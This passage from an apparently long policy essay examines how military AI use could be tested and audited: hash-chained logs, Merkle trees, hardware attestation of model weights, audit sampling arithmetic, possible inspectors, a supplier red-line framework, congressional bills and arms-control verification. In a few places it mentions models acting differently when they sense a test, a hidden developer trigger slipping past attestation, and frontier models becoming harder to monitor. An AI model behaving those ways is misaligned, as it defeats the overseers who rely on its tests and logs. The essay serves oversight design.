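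Testing small changes in wording multiplies the work. The researchers turned the benchmark's 151 scenarios into 9,514 English prompts by substituting countries and adding sentences. Running each prompt five times in each of four languages would produce about 190,000 answers per model. A computer can count multiple-choice answers, but a person would have to read written advice. Reading 190,000 answers at one minute each would take nearly 3,200 hours, or almost two weeks of work for all 46 people in the Pentagon's reduced operational test office.

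The testers would have to start again when the next model arrived, and Hegseth's 30-day target for adopting new models leaves little time for that. When Scale AI announced the benchmark on December 3, 2026, the OpenAI model in it was GPT-5.2, but OpenAI had already released GPT-6.2 Astra. Engineers who update a missile's software can usually list what they changed and concentrate their tests there. A new language model can behave differently from its predecessor on any subject, so a good result for the old model is weak evidence about the new one.

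Even models from the same company and generation can behave differently. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), an informal experiment, asked models whether to destroy a missile battery, which would save 1,000 of their own civilians but kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 attacked in none of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American and in 27 of 32 when they were Iranian. The pattern was weaker in Claude Haiku 5.5 and did not appear in Claude Opus 5.5, so a department that tested only Opus before fielding Sonnet would have missed it.

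A model hosted in a supplier's cloud can also change between the test and its use. League and Dawson want researchers either to work closely with suppliers or to store the weights themselves, so that the model does not change during a study. Fixing the weights is not enough, because a model may behave differently once a customer adds its own instructions, documents and tools, as Jensen and colleagues point out. If the department rewrites its standing instructions to the model, it has changed the system it tested, even if the model itself is the same.

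### Testing after deployment

Tests on real work can measure a model's error rate on a particular task, which war games cannot. Suppose analysts use a model to list ships that changed course near a port. A month later, a reviewer compares 1,000 of its answers with tracking records and finds that 30 missed a ship. The error rate for that task, in that office and with that version of the model, is about 3 percent. The reviewer can also reword some of the requests and resubmit them to see how often the answers change.

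Before switching to a new version of a model, the department could run it alongside the old one for a few weeks on copies of real requests, with nobody acting on the new version's answers. Reviewers could then examine the cases where the two gave different answers. Real requests also give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. If the new version performed worse, the department could keep the old one, if it still had the weights or the supplier still offered the model.

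This kind of testing needs complete logs and people with time to read them. It may also become less dependable, since the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. It works best for common tasks whose answers someone can later check. Nuclear crises are too rare to provide a sample, and after one, nobody could be sure what would have happened if the leaders had followed different advice.

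## Proposals for independent checks inside classified systems

Reviewing a model's real work proves little if the agency under review can edit the logs, run a different model from the one it reports, or choose which entries the reviewers see. Engineers already have tools against each of these problems, mostly from ordinary computer security. It is harder to decide who may use those tools on a classified network and what that person can do about a violation.

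### Logs that reveal tampering

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. With a sound hash function, nobody can feasibly find two texts that share a hash.

A tamper-evident log uses hashes to tie each entry to all the earlier ones. Suppose an analyst asks a model about ships near a port, and the system writes the request as entry 1 and hashes it. For every later entry, the system hashes the new entry together with the previous hash:

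h_i = H(h_(i−1), entry_i)

Here H is the hash function, entry_i is the new entry and h_i is the new hash. The hash of entry 500 therefore depends on all 500 entries. If an administrator later removes a name from entry 200, that entry's hash changes, and so does every hash after it.

An administrator with full access could recompute hashes 200 to 500 and leave a log that looks consistent. An inspector can detect this if an outsider already holds a copy of hash 500. The inspector recomputes the chain from the log the agency presents, and if the result differs from the outsider's copy, someone has changed the log.

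With SHA-256, a common hash function, that copy is only 32 bytes long. It reveals nothing about the entries as long as the system adds a random number to each one, so that nobody can test guesses against the hash. If the agency sends out a hash every hour, regardless of activity, the hashes also don't show how much people are using the model. Claude Gov's risk scores would have shown the level of use if the Pentagon had sent them to Anthropic.

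The inspector needs the whole log to check a simple chain. A variant called a Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing those hashes in pairs, and so on until one is left. The agency can then prove to a court that one entry in a log of a million is genuine by handing over that entry and 20 hashes, without revealing the other entries.

These measures do not help with requests that nobody logged, such as those an analyst runs on a copy of the weights on an unregistered laptop. If the software records a false entry, the chain preserves it. An administrator can also alter the latest entries before the next hourly hash goes out. A mismatch shows that someone changed the log, but not what it originally contained.

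Inspectors can partly make up for missing log entries by measuring how much computing the servers did. If it was enough for about 1.2 million requests and the log contains a million, the inspector should ask about the other 200,000 or so. Microsoft's investigators used a similar measure, the amount of storage Israel's defence ministry was using.

### Proving which model is running

A log entry names the model version that produced an answer, but someone may have altered the model or switched off its classifier. Attestation lets hardware prove what a computer is running. When a server starts, a security chip records a hash of each program before it runs. The system can also record hashes of the weights, the standing instructions and the classifier's settings. Software can add to this record but can't overwrite it.

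To check the server, an inspector sends the chip a random number. The chip signs that number and its recorded hashes with a secret key that never leaves the chip. The inspector verifies the signature with the matching public key from the manufacturer, then compares the hashes with those of the version that testers approved. The random number prevents the agency from replaying an old answer. On an air-gapped network, a cleared inspector can carry the number in and the signed answer out. The inspector needs only the hash of the weights, so the supplier doesn't have to hand over the weights.

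If an agency has retrained a model to stop refusing requests, the hashes will not match. But a match shows only that the model is the one the testers approved. If the developer hid a trigger that the testers missed, the model will still pass. Attestation also covers only the machines the inspector knows about, and it relies on the manufacturer and on nobody having extracted the key from the chip. Routine changes also need approval, so a department that rewrites its standing instructions every week has to get a new set of hashes approved each time.

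### How many requests an auditor must read

An auditor with a complete log still has to find the violations in it. If a share p of requests breaks a rule and the auditor reads n requests at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When one request in 1,000 breaks a rule, a sample of 3,000 gives a 95 percent chance. When the rate is one in 100,000, the same chance requires about 300,000 requests, which at a minute each would take one person 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of work.

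The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every violation. An auditor who recognises only half of them must read about 6,000 requests instead of 3,000. Sampling requests at random is also bad at finding misuse spread over many requests. If an analyst asked 400 questions about one person in a log of a million entries, a sample of 3,000 would contain about one of them, which would look like routine work. To catch that analyst, the auditor should pick users at random and read a month of each user's requests.

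A classifier can narrow the search for violations. Suppose a million requests contain ten violations, and the classifier detects 90 percent of violations but also flags 1 percent of harmless requests. It will flag about nine violations and 10,000 harmless requests, so only one flag in roughly 1,100 will be correct.

| What the auditor reads | Requests | Time at one minute each | Violations found, on average |
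|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 3,000 | 50 hours | 0.03 |
| Larger random sample | 300,000 | 5,000 hours | 3 |
| Everything the classifier flags | About 10,000 | 167 hours | 9 |
| The whole log | 1,000,000 | 16,667 hours | 10 |

The classifier is clearly worth having, but reviewing its flags is tedious, and someone who has dismissed a thousand false alarms in a row may well dismiss the next flag even if it is real. The overseer can test for this by planting violations, such as false entries on a target list. Planted violations also help measure what the classifier misses, but only for the kinds of misuse the overseer thought of.

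### Who could inspect

An inspector of a classified model needs a security clearance, enough technical knowledge to interpret the logs, and independence from the people who use the model. Each of the obvious candidates lacks at least one of these.

| Inspector | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors general, the departments' internal watchdogs | They have clearances and can demand documents | The president can dismiss them, and the defense secretary can halt some inquiries into operations or intelligence |
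| Congressional committees | They control the budget and can summon officials | They have few technical staff and depend on what the department gives them |
| Courts | They can order an agency to stop | Someone has to bring a case, and the people affected rarely know about it |
| Cleared outside auditors | They can combine technical skill with having no stake in the programme | The government grants their clearances and can withdraw them |
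| The supplier's cleared staff | They know the model best | Their employer wants to keep the contract, and secrecy limits whom they can tell |

The surveillance court that oversees Section 702 searches shows that independence is not enough, because its judges depended on audits of the searches the FBI had chosen to record. A technical team working for an inspector general or a congressional committee could check the hashes and sample the logs itself. The team would be more independent if Congress funded it and gave its members fixed terms.

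The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, already does some related work. In 2025 it recommended that the Pentagon find a way to measure progress on its programme for linking the sensors and commanders of all the armed forces and their allies, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Reading what a programme's users ask a model is very different from auditing the programme's progress, but the office could hire people to do it.

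### A supplier's red lines and a neutral auditor

The most detailed design for a supplier is *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, a former Google DeepMind employee's draft policy for a company that sells AI to armed forces, police or intelligence agencies. Its author wrote it with Google in mind and included some provisions only so that the company could negotiate them away.

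One of the draft's two red lines bars the company's AI from being part of a system that selects and attacks targets unless an accountable person independently judges each attack. A system fails this test if it recommends targets too quickly for anyone to evaluate them properly, even if a person approves each one. A review of twenty seconds for each name on Lavender's list would almost certainly fail.

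The draft also forbids using the AI to build profiles from bulk data on people who were not already suspects based on specific facts. The ban covers data bought from brokers and data on Americans that an agency collected incidentally. Unlike OpenAI's contract, it would leave no room for surveillance that an agency can call unintentional. Profiling anyone in the United States would require a judge's approval.

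The company would enforce these limits by controlling where its models run. Any model used for targeting or for analysing individuals would have to stay connected to the company, which could monitor its use and suspend the service within 72 hours of finding good reason to suspect a violation. On air-gapped networks, the company would supply only narrow models, for tasks such as translation or predicting when equipment needs maintenance, and their licences would expire after 12 months. Its researchers would first try to remove the models' other abilities thoroughly enough that restoring them would not be worthwhile.

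These rules would have barred Anthropic from supplying a general-purpose model like Claude Gov to air-gapped networks. But they permit translation and transcription there, which an agency needs to search millions of intercepted phone calls. The draft bans surveillance on such networks, but the company could not see whether the agency was transcribing training lectures or private conversations. The software would also keep running after its licence expired, unless the company had built in a timer. The policy does not cover ordinary cloud storage, so it would not have applied to the storage that Microsoft sold to Unit 8200.

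The draft proposes that a neutral auditor, acceptable to both the company and the government, verify compliance. If a contract allowed "all lawful use", cleared staff at the company would also read the government's legal memoranda on the intended uses. This would be a real improvement on a supplier checking its own customer, but the draft doesn't explain how the two sides would choose the auditor, who would pay, or which logs the auditor could read. The government could block any auditor it disliked by withholding its agreement.

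A seven-member review body inside the company would assess contracts. At least four members would come from AI research and two from teams that work with government customers. The body could not block a contract, but it could stop the company from removing its monitoring tools. Only the chief scientist or the chief executive could override its findings, and an annual report to the company's AI staff would include the number of overrides. Employees could refuse to keep working on a project if they learned that management had overridden a finding about it.

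These reports would stay inside the company. A company lawyer would attend the review body's meetings so that its findings counted as confidential legal advice, which the author expects would let the company withhold them from anyone who sued it. A court might disagree, but if the plan worked, judges would not see the best evidence of a violation.

American policy is a bigger obstacle. The draft requires the company to keep the ability to suspend its service, which NSPM-11 directs agencies not to allow in systems their missions depend on. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic, the Pentagon could also treat the red lines as a supply-chain risk. Google would therefore risk its Pentagon business by adopting the policy, though it might be able to agree on similar terms with a police force or an allied government.

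### What Congress has passed and proposed

Congress can impose checks without the agreement of suppliers or the Pentagon. Its defence act for fiscal year 2026 already requires the Pentagon to report waivers of its autonomous weapons directive to the defence committees. Each report must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and how long the waiver should last, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. Lawfare notes that the act also lets Congress see some of the Pentagon's legal analysis and requires each intelligence agency to track the safety and effectiveness of its AI. Under these rules, Congress learns about whole systems but not about their daily use.

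Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act on March 17, 2026. Her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) lists three prohibited uses of AI, including launching nuclear weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The third is killing with autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment and supervision, according to Responsible Statecraft. The Pentagon would have to notify Congress of waivers and major changes within five days, according to Congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, a third-party summary. In May and June, five senators introduced military AI bills, Just Security reported. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would bar most fully autonomous weapons, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*, and would also ban AI from choosing targets for nuclear weapons.

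The Senate Armed Services Committee then put its own rules into the annual defence bill, which it approved in June by 18 votes to 9. According to the Arms Control Association, the rules mostly follow a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed and include large parts of one by Senator Mark Kelly. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop military AI systems, and the systems would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses in one place. AI would not be allowed to decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

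The draft also bans using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The Arms Control Association considers the draft's protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' bills.

Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026) describes the bill as writing the Pentagon's existing review process into law. That process can approve weapons that select their own targets, so Small Wars Journal (2026) overstated the effect of Kelly's amendment when it reported that the amendment would prevent the Pentagon from removing humans from the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. The main benefit of putting the process into law is that a defense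 secretary could no longer abolish it alone.

The target-selection records would be the bill's most useful addition for an inspector. After a strike like the one in Minab, they could show which source put the school on the target list. The Arms Control Association's account does not mention any outsider with a right to read them. The bill would have the Pentagon's operational test office check that the systems work in realistic conditions, but the administration's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

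The House version covers autonomous weapons more briefly and leaves more to the Pentagon, but it also addresses software that only makes recommendations. The department would have to write guidelines for AI that helps plan operations, develop targets or "materially influence" decisions to use force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Those guidelines would cover the Maven Smart System, which is not subject to the directive's senior review. A summary by the House Armed Services Committee also describes a programme for reporting and fixing AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

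The House passed its bill on July 22. On December 8 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text negotiated from the House and Senate versions, but the committee's announcement does not mention the rules on AI. The negotiated bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), contains a section on the operational test office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports. The bill is not law until both chambers pass it and the president signs it.

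### Secrecy, speed and divided command

Every extra reader of a complete log makes a leak more likely, so the log should stay inside the agency, where a few cleared inspectors can read it. Only the log's hashes, which reveal no secrets, need to leave the agency.

Inspectors' conclusions are harder to get out of a classified system than hashes are. Under the supplier framework, cleared reviewers would write unclassified summaries for their colleagues, and the company would treat these as its own documents, which it would argue the government cannot classify. The government would probably dispute that, since even "this targeting system lacks adequate human review" could reveal something secret about an operation. Reviewers would have outside lawyers in such a dispute, but a reviewer who might lose a clearance has a strong reason to write as little as possible.

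Delay is a weaker objection to logging than to approval in advance. Computing a hash takes far less than a second, and an auditor who reads a request a month later doesn't delay the operation. For approval in advance, the framework gives its reviewers ten working days for a sensitive contract and lets them extend that by another ten, so a review could last four weeks. That is tolerable before signing a contract, but too long to wait for permission to defend a base.

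Divided command raises the worry that someone outside the armed forces could interfere with an operation. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* describes fears that contractors could shut off or restrict military systems for arbitrary reasons. The framework's 72-hour suspension would give a company that kind of power, although its leaders could restrict a single use instead if a full shutdown would endanger people. An inspector who can only read logs leaves the commander in charge.

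An inspector with no power to stop anything may find a serious violation and watch it continue. One answer is to let the inspector report directly to someone who already has authority over the commander, such as the secretary, a court or a congressional committee. This would be too slow to stop a strike, but it could stop a surveillance programme that runs for months.

### Checks between states

A rival government can't expect the access to an American base that an inspector general has. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* explains the difficulty using two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and SS-25, which looked the same from outside. A treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. AI has no comparable physical sign of what it will do, and methods for examining a model's inner workings aren't yet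 conclusive enough for experts to agree on the results.

Lamberth and Scharre add in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that a weapon with banned software can look exactly like one without it. Inspectors could examine the software itself, but the owner could install a different version as soon as they left. A device that reported every change would reveal the switch, but an ordinary update just before a war might then look like a violation. A state could instead put the permitted software into memory that nobody can rewrite, but its engineers could not then fix faults.

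Attestation would help only if both sides trusted the chip. A Chinese inspector would have little reason to trust an American-made chip in an American weapon, and vice versa. Inspections could also reveal weaknesses that an enemy might exploit.

Governments could regulate computing hardware rather than weapons. Training the most advanced models takes thousands of specialised chips, which are easier to track than software. Lamberth and Scharre think such controls could work even if some chips got through, because a violator would need so many. But running a finished model takes far less computing than training one, and training methods keep improving. From 2012 to 2021, the computing needed to reach a given level of image recognition halved every nine months, a reduction of about 4,000-fold. Limits on large computing centres also wouldn't cover small computers such as the Nvidia one in the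 drone that hit Zaporizhzhia.

States could also regulate behaviour that others can see, for example by agreeing on how uncrewed warships must act near other vessels, whatever software the ships use. An opponent could check compliance at sea but not inside a headquarters, so this approach would not work for AI that advises on nuclear launches or recommends targets.

Mistakes could undermine even a rule that both sides wanted to keep. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany avoided bombing each other's cities. Then German bombers went off course and hit central London in August 1940, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint collapsed. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a target could have the same effect, because the victim can't easily tell an error from a deliberate violation. The attacker could offer its logs as evidence, but they would help only if the other side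 believed them.

Governments at the UN talks in Geneva left open whether an agreement would be legally binding. Lamberth and Scharre find that fear of retaliation has done more than legal status to make states comply. Simple bans have also lasted better in war than rules with exceptions.

Limits on physical features such as size, range and payload are the simplest to verify. If states feared swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could ban all small armed drones, including those a person steers. Cold War treaties did something similar by banning whole classes of missile instead of only those with nuclear warheads. But a ban on small armed drones would take away many weapons that armies want to keep. Arms control has mostly succeeded with weapons that were not especially valuable, and Russia and Ukraine both depend heavily on small drones.
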